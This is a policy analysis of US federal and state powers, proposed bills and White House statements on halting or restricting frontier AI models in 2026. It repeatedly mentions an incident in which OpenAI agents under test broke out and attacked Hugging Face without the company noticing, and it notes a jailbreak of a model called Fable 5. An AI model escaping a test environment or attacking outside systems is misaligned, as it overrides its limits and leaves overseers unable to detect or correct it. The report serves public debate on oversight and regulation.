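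Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told an interviewer on 16 September that the United States should let companies develop products and enforce existing laws when something goes wrong, instead of regulating in advance as Europe does. BOL News' *Pentagon's Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes* quotes him as saying of the Hugging Face attack, "I don't know what kind of regulation would stop that from happening". That is a fair challenge to anyone who proposes a vague safety law, but enforcing existing laws would not have stopped the attack either, since computer crime laws were already in force when it happened in July.

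Victims can also sue. Sacks argued that product liability gives companies good reason to be careful, but it covers products that a company has sold or supplied, not agents under test. The victim of an attack like the one on Hugging Face would more naturally claim negligence, and would have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the loss. The federal computer crime law also allows some private lawsuits, but not for the negligent design of software.

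FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson suggested in September that developers should be liable for hacks that result from their instructions to agents in cybersecurity tests. A clear rule like this would encourage companies to isolate their tests properly. But companies could still run the tests, and a victim would normally have to suffer a loss before going to court.

### What the states can do

State attorneys general enforce their own consumer protection laws and can often ask a judge to order a company to change its conduct. Eight of them sued OpenAI in October, the day before news of the FTC's subpoenas. A headline in The News describes a suit by eight states over ChatGPT's risks to young people's safety and mental health, and those risks have little to do with agents escaping from tests.

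California sued OpenAI on 16 November, four months after the attack on Hugging Face. The state alleges that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). If the state wins, companies will know that they can be held responsible for a model they have not released.

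California also has a law that applies to AI companies before anyone is hurt. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report certain serious incidents to the state. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The penalty for a violation can reach $1 million, a small sum for a company that spends billions on chips. The state has also legislated on auditors. Audits and reports may reveal a danger early, but the act does not let California order a company to stop training.

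These state powers fit awkwardly with Kratsios's argument. He was speaking about the federal government, and the December 2025 order he was told to follow up on was an attempt to override state AI laws. If Congress overrode those laws without replacing them with something similar, government would have fewer tools overall.

### Requests without legal force

Officials sometimes ask a company to hold back a model without ordering it to. In June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request and delayed the full public launch. Altman complained that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal", Sobhan reported. He said this two weeks after Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, so developers already knew what might happen if they refused.

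The New York Times reported that in early December the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, and to leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public. They did not announce a pause, but said in a joint statement on 5 December that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to prevent their models from helping to develop new attacks.

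Informal requests are the most flexible tool, because an official can ask a company to stop anything, including research that no statute covers. They are also the easiest to refuse or to follow only in part. Nobody has to publish them, so outsiders may never learn what the government asked for or why.

### Training, internal use and missing information

The table sets these powers against the stages at which a model can do harm.

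| Tool | Who acts | Reach before public release | Can it work before harm? | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export control letter | Commerce Department | Foreign employees' access to a model | Yes | Binding, with penalties |
| June order and August framework | NSA and other agencies, if the developer agrees | Tests of a model that is nearly ready | Yes | Voluntary |
| FTC action | FTC, usually through a court | Company records; conduct likely to injure consumers | In principle | Binding once ordered |
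| Criminal law | Federal prosecutors | Any stage, if somebody intended a crime | Rarely | Fines and prison |
| Private lawsuits | Victims | Any stage, once there is a loss | Mostly by deterrence | Damages |
| State action | Attorneys general and state agencies | In California, reports on internal use | Reports can; suits seldom do | Penalties and court orders |
| Informal request | Any official | Any stage, including research | Yes | None |

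None of these tools clearly lets a federal official halt a training run because the resulting model might be dangerous. The closest recent precedent was a 2023 order that only required reporting. In it, President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industry and national security, to make companies tell the government about their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

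The government has almost as little power over a company's internal use of a model. Lutnick's letter did affect internal use in June, when Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to the two models, but it would have let their American colleagues keep using them. An export rule cannot easily stop an American company from running a dangerous model on American computers with American staff, which is the setting where recursive self-improvement would begin.

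In the summer of 2026, officials persuaded OpenAI to keep GPT-5.6 from the general public. About two weeks later, GPT-5.6 Sol was among the models that attacked Hugging Face.

The government's powers are also weak over models whose weights anyone can download. Export rules generally do not cover software that a developer has already published, so officials would have to learn about the model and act before publication.

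The government often lacks that knowledge. It learned of the Fable 5 jailbreak from another company's researchers, and OpenAI could not have warned it of the July attack because OpenAI had not noticed the attack. Kratsios's claim that a shortage of tools is not the problem is therefore reasonable when a flawed model is already on the market, because officials can see the product and rivals have a reason to complain, but the claim is much weaker when a danger exists only inside a company.

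The government's own testers are the obvious people to close that gap, but their independence is in doubt. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This could help a warning reach someone with the power to act on it, but an administration that has promised never to stifle AI could also play the warning down more easily.

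## What new rules were proposed, and what are the arguments for and against them?

When Kratsios told worried companies that they could stop on their own, no existing law clearly let a federal official halt a training run. At least two bills in Congress would have changed that, and several looser proposals would have given the government more say over which models the public could use. They differ most on whether a developer would have to show that a model is safe before releasing it, or the government would have to show that it is dangerous before interfering.

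### Approval on the model of drugs

One of the strictest ideas came from the White House. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, told Fox Business that officials were studying an order that would allow risky future models to be released to the public only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to The Hill's *White House scrambles to tame AI fears* (2026). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a new drug off the market until it is satisfied with the maker's evidence. A similar AI regulator could block a model by not approving it. Hassett did not say who would do the testing or how safe a model would have to be.

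The idea was dropped within the month. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, responded that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers" (Kahn, 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*). The order that Trump was due to sign on 21 May only invited companies to submit models for testing up to 90 days before release, but he called off the signing after hearing from Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg. Sacks had earlier indicated he would not oppose voluntary testing, but he then told Trump that it could become licensing in practice and that a later administration might make it compulsory. The order of 2 June cut the period to 30 days and specified that it created no compulsory licence.

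Sacks had a point. Within two months Jeffrey Kessler was telling Congress that companies which ignored the voluntary process might face export controls.

### Approval on the model of aircraft

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed treating frontier models like aeroplanes, which the Federal Aviation Administration must certify before they carry passengers. Outside testers would check each powerful model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. If a model failed, the government could block or reverse its release. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* said the proposal went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

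The detailed framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay is milder than the comparison with aircraft suggests. It would cover developers that use more than 10²⁵ calculations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) to train a model and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to publish a risk report every six months and have an independent evaluator review it. But the framework only lists options for blocking models. Under one option, an agency could act only on a specific failing, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and not on its own view of the danger. It might also have to sue to get a remedy.

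### The FRONTIER Act

The main safety bill before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times Anthropic's figure, and puts heavier duties on bigger companies. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), there are three tiers:

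- Every frontier developer must publish a report on the capabilities and risks of each new model, and tell the government about serious safety incidents.
- A developer with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years must also publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly audit.
- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period must also retain an independent verification organisation, which the Commerce Department licenses. The verifier can see unredacted records at any time.

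A verifier that finds an "imminent catastrophic risk" has 72 hours to report it to the commerce secretary, who may then suspend the development, release or internal use of the model. A provisional order expires after 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only after a new finding. The company can demand a quick hearing, where the secretary must justify the order. After that, the company can go to court.

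This would let an official stop a training run, but only in an emergency. A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending", so a company could argue that a model months from completion does not yet pose an imminent risk. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses earlier.

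The summary also makes these orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick's June letter about Fable 5 would have been hard to justify on that ground, because the definition of that risk covers help with cyber weapons only if the help is not publicly available elsewhere, and Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same things. Lutnick might still have used export law by citing a different reason.

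Verifiers would apply a looser test in their ordinary work. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have them judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. Suppose a verifier expects $50 billion in benefits from a model and sees a 1 per cent chance that it will cause a $2 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $20 billion, so the model passes, though nobody would certify an aircraft on those terms. Commerce could set stricter minimum requirements for assessments, but a popular model's benefits are so large that it might pass this test despite a substantial risk of catastrophe.

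The bill also lets officials raise the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations but not lower it. If training becomes more efficient, dangerous models could fall below the threshold. Anthropic anticipates this problem in its framework and suggests eventually judging models by what they can do.

### Anthropic's October draft

On 16 October Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing congressional offices its own bill, which CNA summarises in *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Commerce could ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, but no other federal body could suspend one. The harm would have to be foreseeable and imminent, with the same thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion. The bill would also override some state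 laws.

Safety advocates were angry, and Zvi collected their objections in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin pointed out that Commerce would have to show why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and that the judge would have to consider how a suspension would harm the developer. He also thought the draft would stop state courts from suspending dangerous models. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He objected that the government would not license the auditors, so they would compete to offer companies the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

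Bullock also gave the best argument for a weak blocking power, which is that a president who disliked a company could abuse a stronger power. Anthropic had reason to worry about that after June. But a requirement to go to court already protects companies from arbitrary orders, so the draft did not also need such a demanding standard.

Zvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces a reply that Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, made two days after the leak. Cimino said the bar for blocking a model "can't be so high that the power never gets used", and promised to narrow the override of state law and reconsider the thresholds. He also noted that the draft let a court halt internal use and required companies to report a model that broke out of a test into outside systems. Zvi had complained that an attack like the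 one on Hugging Face would trigger nothing under the thresholds. Such an attack would not be enough to block a model, but on Cimino's account the company would have to report it.

Overriding state law matters because states are already using their powers. According to Zvi, the eight states that sued OpenAI in October also asked the court to stop further testing of advanced models until OpenAI has adequate safeguards.

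*Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026) reports that Sacks attacked the draft from the other side, saying its lower threshold for a frontier model could include much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups. His objection is about which companies the rules should cover, and a revenue or spending test like the one in Anthropic's June framework would largely answer it.

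The table compares these proposals with the strictest bill in Congress, from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar. The bill carries penalties of up to 20 years in prison (Landes, 2026, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*).

| Proposal | Models covered | Who tests | Who can block a model, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassett's idea, May | Future models that might create vulnerabilities | Not specified | The government, until the model is "proven safe" |
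| Anthropic's framework, June | Above 10²⁵ calculations, from large developers | The developer and an independent evaluator | An agency, perhaps through a court, after a failed or missing evaluation |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Above 10²⁶ calculations | Licensed verifiers, for the largest developers | The commerce secretary, if catastrophe is imminent |
| Sanders and Casar, September | Above 10²⁵ calculations | A federal review process that does not yet exist | Nobody has to act: the pause is automatic until the process exists |
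| Anthropic's draft, October | Frontier models | Registered evaluators, whom developers may pay | A federal judge, at Commerce's request, if catastrophe is imminent |

### Would binding rules cause delay?

Opponents of binding rules worry most about delay. In *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, the newsletter writer amuseonx imagines a system in which only three firms are qualified to inspect and every appointment takes nine months. "The shortage does the work a ban would have done," he writes. This is a strong argument against drug-style approval, since Amodei's own essay says drugs usually take seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, and a frontier model can look dated after one. The argument also applies to Representative Josh Gottheimer's plan for mandatory government review of the most advanced models.

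The argument is weaker against the FRONTIER Act, because a company would not need a verifier's approval before each release. Even a fixed waiting period would not necessarily make releases less frequent. A company that finishes a model every four months and waits 90 days before releasing it still releases one every four months, each about three months later than it otherwise would. The bigger problem is that the company can still use the model internally during the wait.

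Congress might also write the wrong rules. Amodei concedes this, saying that in Anthropic's experience, requirements of little value can easily take up 95 per cent of the effort of complying with a fixed list, while some of the biggest dangers are not on the list. A statute may also take years to change, whereas a company can rewrite its own policy in a week. The FRONTIER Act partly deals with this by letting verifiers choose and update their own methods, and letting Commerce revoke the licences of verifiers whose methods become obsolete.

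Emil Michael's question about what regulation would have stopped the Hugging Face attack is harder to answer. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have required OpenAI to report its loss of control over the agents, but OpenAI would first have had to notice it. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, saw this gap and in August asked for new language on containment, meaning how companies keep models inside a test (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). A rule that agents under test must have no route to the internet would at least have addressed the right problem.

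### Small firms, open models and capture

The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) argues that Anthropic can afford complicated rules but a ten-person start-up cannot. The current bills mostly avoid this problem. The FRONTIER Act would require a safety framework only from companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI, and would make them retain a verifier only once they have spent $10 billion. Even amuseonx, who dislikes the bill, accepts that "a garage lab" would not face the licensing system on its first day.

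The objection is stronger for open models, whose weights anyone can download. Anthropic could add a safeguard to Fable 5 after release, but an open developer can't add one to copies people have already downloaded, so a careful regulator would have to be stricter with open developers before release. The FRONTIER Act does not ban open models, but it can treat the release of weights as a major change that requires a new risk assessment. That seems reasonable for a step that can't be undone, though it puts open developers at a disadvantage. American rules also would not stop Chinese companies from publishing comparable models.

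Regulatory capture is a real danger, and AI companies are trying to shape the law. OpenAI's lobbyists support parts of the FRONTIER Act, according to amuseonx, and Anthropic wrote its own bill. People who warn of capture usually worry that a big company will seek rules too strict for small rivals to meet. Critics of the October draft had almost the opposite concern, that a big company wanted rules too weak to restrain it. Both concerns are reasons for Congress to write the rules without starting from a company's draft, but having no rules would give companies even more control.

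A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one. Anthropic's framework suggests paying evaluators from a common fund and assigning them at random in risky cases. The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to prove they are independent of the industry and would have Congress's auditors report on the market every year.

### China and the pace of American AI

Trump called off the May signing, Kahn reported, because the United States was ahead in AI and he did not "want to do anything that's going to get in the way" of that. Whether a slowdown would end the US lead depends on how long it lasts and how many companies it covers. In June, Sacks put the lead at six to nine months. A 90-day order under the FRONTIER Act would last a third to a half as long as that lead, but it would apply only to the company that received it, and that company's American rivals could continue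 their work.

This argument is much stronger against the Sanders and Casar bill, which would stop every American developer above the threshold until Congress and the agencies had set up a review process. Nobody knows how long that would take.

### The case for making rules binding

A law would apply to all American competitors at once, which would address the companies' main reason for not stopping alone, at least within the United States. But that helps only if the law requires restraint, and the FRONTIER Act mostly requires companies to write down their own limits and let others check them.

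Binding rules can also prevent harm, whereas lawsuits and prosecutions mostly come after it. Prevention matters more for AI than for most products, because a company cannot recall stolen weights or undo a loss of control over a large group of agents.

Without such rules, the people who build a model and will profit from selling it also decide whether it is too dangerous. Even if they are honest, they may misjudge the danger. OpenAI missed the July attack, and an outside verifier with full access would have had some chance of noticing it. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that private checkers are not enough and that the government must keep the authority to act when they fail. The FRONTIER Act roughly follows this approach, but its emergency test is so demanding that officials might have to wait months to act while a verifier's warnings are ignored.

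### What the public wants

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 per cent of American adults worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Asked about slowing AI development, 55 per cent said it would be a good thing and 13 per cent a bad thing. Most wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards. The poll closed on the day of Kratsios's interview and was published on 22 September. It surveyed 1,277 adults online over four days, with a margin of error of 3 points, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Poll*.

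In the same poll, 73 per cent said it was more important for the United States to develop AI "safely and responsibly", while 23 per cent said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. Many people would rather not choose between the two. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, with a margin of error of 2.5 points, in which most people wanted AI to develop more slowly and also wanted the United States to develop it faster than China. Very few wanted to stop it completely. Respondents held companies and the government jointly responsible for managing it.

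*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports similar results from a September survey by AP-NORC, a polling centre. Eight in ten adults thought keeping AI under human control should be a government priority. In Pew's August survey, more than half of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, but that survey measured how people felt about AI, not whether they supported any law.

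A poll of Republican voters published on 22 May asked about measures closer to the actual proposals. Kahn reports that 79 per cent wanted the government to test models before release and 87 per cent wanted it to be able to block those that threaten national security. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, ran the poll, and the second question was about models already described as threats, which few people would want the government to let through. Still, the result makes it hard to describe testing as a Democratic cause. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, also signed an open letter that month asking Trump to test and approve powerful models before their release.

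### What Congress has done

Congress has passed none of these bills. On 17 September Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and perhaps a floor vote in December, as part of a larger package, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune, were preparing a bipartisan bill. It was the only bill with a chance before 2027, according to sources who spoke to Gold (2026) for *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*. The senators came close to proposing it, but disagreements with Anthropic put the deal on hold, according to a Punchbowl report cited by Newsquawk (2026).

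After the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections, Trahan began rewriting the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes by 1 December, and she may go ahead without him (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Her version would require companies to report more incidents, disclose their work on recursive self-improvement and have that work audited.

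Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the revised bill would also let stricter state laws stand. The original bill would have barred new state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, the research institute AVERI had called the original the strongest federal proposal to date, but wanted state laws to remain until their federal replacements were ready. That request was sensible because large developers would have had a year after the bill became law to publish their safety frameworks.

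The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors must then reintroduce any bill that has not passed. Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, is in line to chair the House committee that handles the FRONTIER Act, according to *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026). The Democrats will have at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. If Trump vetoed a safety bill and every member voted, they would need up to 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override the veto.

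## Did the rest of the administration agree, and what did it do next?

Congress had passed no new law, so frontier AI companies had to work out what the administration wanted from them, and in late September its position looked confusing. On 19 September, Trump promised that the government would not hinder the AI industry's growth. The next day, Kratsios told companies that they could pause if they had safety concerns. Some coverage concluded that the president and his science adviser disagreed.

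Kratsios and Trump were mostly answering different questions. Kratsios said that a company may stop if it chooses, which someone can accept while still hoping that every company continues. Trump was rejecting the idea that the industry should stop. The administration would be truly split only if an official forbade companies to pause or told the whole industry that it should.

### What Trump, Vance and Clayton said about pausing

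Trump first responded on 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay, while at his golf resort in Ireland. He told reporters, "We can put guardrails, we can do this and that," but complained that "negative forces" were raising the subject, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). By the next day he had taken a harder line, writing on Truth Social, his social media platform, that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. He also called warnings that AI would destroy humanity a "HOAX", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a 'Hoax'*.

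In the same posts, Trump wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, and that his administration had stopped people in the industry from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. Kratsios repeated both claims on Fox News six days later, and the two men agreed almost completely about the government's powers.

On 19 September Trump announced that he would form an "AI Force" and appoint an AI czar. He wrote that the government would "cherish" the industry, "help it, and watch over it, as it grows" (Ma, 2026, *Trump vows to create an 'AI Force' and nods to justice system*). He also promised not to "hinder or stifle" it. That promise was about the government's actions, so a company could still slow itself down without contradicting him.

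Vice President JD Vance was less dismissive of the risks but suspicious of the companies. He told reporters that their appeals for regulation felt "a little bit to me like a bit of a Trojan horse", according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation*, published on 14 September. He did not say what hidden motive he suspected. Asked about a pause, he said the administration was concerned and wanted to "regulate smartly" while staying ahead of China.

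Vance had given the companies almost the same advice several days before Kratsios. On the *All-In* podcast, he mocked executives who say they have built Frankenstein and want a world government to deal with it. "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," he said, as Townhall's *Big AI's Regulatory Push Has a Second Target* (2026) reported on 16 September. This went further than Kratsios, who told companies only that they could stop. For dangers already in the world, Vance wanted the companies to give others the tools to defend themselves, and he complained that Anthropic was withholding such tools.

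Jay Clayton, then the director of national intelligence and soon to be Trump's AI czar, sounded furthest from Kratsios. In a CNBC interview in September, he rejected calls for a general pause because other countries were still developing the technology. "I don't think any American should think that that's a good strategy," he said, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). His reason also counts against a pause by one leading American company, at least if its American rivals can't keep the country ahead.

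| Official | One company stopping by choice | The whole industry pausing | New federal rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | Did not address it in these remarks | Against | A strong president and existing law are enough |
| Vance | It should stop if it is building "Frankenstein" | Did not endorse it | Open to rules that Congress and the White House agree on |
| Kratsios | It can stop if it believes its technology is unsafe | Sees no reason for it | Specific rules for each industry and use |
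| Clayton | Did not address it in these remarks | Against | Took no position in these remarks |

None of the four called for an industry-wide pause or said that a company must keep going. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican ally outside the administration, opposed a moratorium in a television interview on 13 September, saying China would overtake the United States. He also said he wanted technology companies to take the lead in making AI safer.

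The officials differed more over legislation. Vance wanted Congress and the White House to agree on lasting rules, whereas Trump wrote as though his own judgement could replace them. The administration had also intervened more in practice than Trump's posts suggest. Besides the Commerce Department's restrictions in June, Ma mentions the Pentagon's attempt to blacklist Anthropic as a supply chain risk, which a judge later ruled illegal.

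### Kratsios at the United Nations

Kratsios spoke to the United Nations Security Council on 23 September, three days after the Fox interview. Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", and that he preferred "superintelligence". Both men now used "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, so their statements about it also cover today's chatbots.

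Kratsios told the council that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. He supported international discussion as long as it did not turn into global governance. Anews' *US totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence* (2026) reported him saying that, given what the government had already done, there was "not a reason to pause its further development".

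This does not contradict what he said on Fox. Kratsios's first statement was about a company with a particular worry, and his second was about the technology as a whole. A company can be free to pause its own work even if there is no reason for the whole industry to pause.

The two statements are harder to reconcile when the leading companies share the same worry. Pachocki and Amodei thought that AI as a whole, not just one faulty product, was advancing faster than anyone's ability to control it. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each reached that conclusion separately and took Kratsios's advice, much of American frontier AI development would stop, and he had told the Security Council that there was no reason for that. His statements fit together easily only if few companies are worried enough to stop, or if the worried companies are wrong.

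Kratsios seemed confident that they were wrong. Sacks had been more careful ten days earlier, when he told the companies, "I don't see what you see in the lab". Kratsios based his confidence on three measures. The government had worked with frontier companies on testing new models, set up clearinghouses to coordinate the repair of software flaws, and clarified how law enforcement could deal with harmful uses of AI. None of these would have alerted the government to the July attack, because the testing was voluntary, the clearinghouses deal with flaws only after somebody has found them, and law enforcement deals with people who misuse AI.

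Kratsios's earlier record makes it unlikely that the White House pulled him back into line after his Fox News appearance. At a February session in India on exporting American AI, he had already said "we totally reject global governance of AI", according to Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. He argued that bureaucracy and centralised control would keep countries from benefiting from AI. He was also promoting American technology to a foreign audience, and a global regulator could hinder those sales.

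Kratsios had never argued against all AI rules. In late 2025 he told ministers from the G7, a group of seven large, rich democracies, that complete deregulation would not bring AI's full benefits. At the Security Council he said that Americans' representatives would "legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf", and he advised other countries to do the same for their own citizens. His view seems to have been stable for about a year. He accepted national rules for particular uses of AI, opposed any global authority, and left the decision to slow down to the companies.

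Many people at the United Nations wanted more than that. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic urged the Security Council to cooperate internationally on AI's risks. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for "a single set of global principles and standards", while Argentina's president, Javier Milei, sided with Trump against regulating in advance, according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026). In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) thought that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" set him apart even from Xi Jinping.

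### A channel to China

Kratsios had told Fox News that avoiding shared risks was the main thing to discuss with China. By the end of that week, the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. The White House announced the agreement after Xi's visit to Washington, and the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the announcement.

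The channel is fairly consistent with Kratsios's speech to the Security Council, because the two governments agreed to talk to each other without setting up a global body or promising to limit what their companies build. He could therefore reject global governance on Wednesday and still welcome the agreement with China at the end of the week.

The announcement did not say what counts as an incident, how quickly a government must report one, or which official would receive the report. The channel also depends on companies telling their governments about incidents. If AI agents from an American company broke into a Chinese hospital's network during a test, Washington could warn Beijing only if the company had noticed the attack and reported it, which OpenAI could not have done in July.

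Trump showed little enthusiasm for doing more. On 29 September, talking about cooperation with China, he said "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading", according to The Korea Times. He seems to have seen safety cooperation as a concession by the country that is ahead. But an incident channel would barely slow the leading country, and an agent that escapes may damage either country, regardless of which one built it.

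### The AI Force becomes a committee

When Trump announced the AI Force on 19 September, he compared it with the Space Force, the military branch he created in his first term. He suggested it would watch for bad behaviour, which the existing criminal and civil courts could deal with. But he gave no structure, budget, leader or start date, as The Indian Express' *Trump wants an 'AI force'. What does that actually mean?* (2026) pointed out.

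On 4 October Trump announced that the body would now be called the Super Intelligence Force and that Clayton would lead it. Its other members include Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Names National Intelligence Director Jay Clayton* (2026). Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, adds Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. These accounts do not list Kratsios as a member, although on Fox News he had welcomed the plan for a czar.

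The force resembles a committee of officials. Trump told it to coordinate the government's work, keep the United States in the lead and talk to consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. He gave it no power of its own over a model, but individual members do have powers. Ferguson can issue subpoenas, and Clayton runs the intelligence agencies that might learn of a foreign attack.

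Clayton is a Wall Street lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term and later led the federal prosecutors in Manhattan. He has no background in the technology industry, according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), but he knows how a regulator makes companies disclose risks to the public. Such disclosure is a large part of what the main AI bills would require.

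He also explained why he puts speed first, telling *The Wall Street Journal* on the eve of his appointment that "the risk of not being first is high." He argued that falling behind would increase the dangers from America's adversaries, and that being first would help the country deal with them. This argument is reasonable when applied to an enemy with better AI. It is much weaker when applied to the danger Amodei had described, in which a company loses control of its own agents, because the leading country would probably face that danger first.

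The force has 120 days to study AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the federal government should do, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), which cites Reuters. Its members will also examine how companies report breaches and hacks, and how the government could respond better with the authority it already has. The work on reporting may be the most useful. The government's main weakness in July was missing information, so a good reporting system would be an improvement, even under a president who wants no slowdown.

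### What the September accord contains

Trump invited technology executives to lunch at the White House after announcing the AI Force and before naming its head. On 29 September he and six of them signed the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence*, subtitled *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*. It is 308 words long, according to an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*.

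Amodei signed for Anthropic, Musk for SpaceXAI and Zuckerberg for Meta. The other three signatories were Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman; and Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, makes the chips most AI companies depend on. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reported that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

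The signatories had disagreed all month. Amodei and Musk had called for a slowdown, while Zuckerberg and Huang had played down the fear of runaway AI and stressed each company's responsibility for its own products, according to Kinnard (2026), in *'We can't stifle it'*. The accord is closer to the second view. It opens with the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each company then commits to four layers of checks, which Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes at length:

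1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. **An internal team.** Employees check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
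3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** The company works with an independent organisation, which assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are working as intended.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and make sure that the company deals with what they find.

Listed American companies check their financial accounts in a similar way, with internal controls, an outside auditor and an independent audit committee of the board. But federal law requires these checks, and a regulator can punish a company that neglects them.

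Unlike most of the government's existing tools, the accord's first layer covers training as well as finished products. The clause about hacking also describes the failure behind the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI had made this commitment before July, its agents' attack would have shown that its controls weren't working, and the auditor would have had good reason to ask why nobody at the company had noticed.

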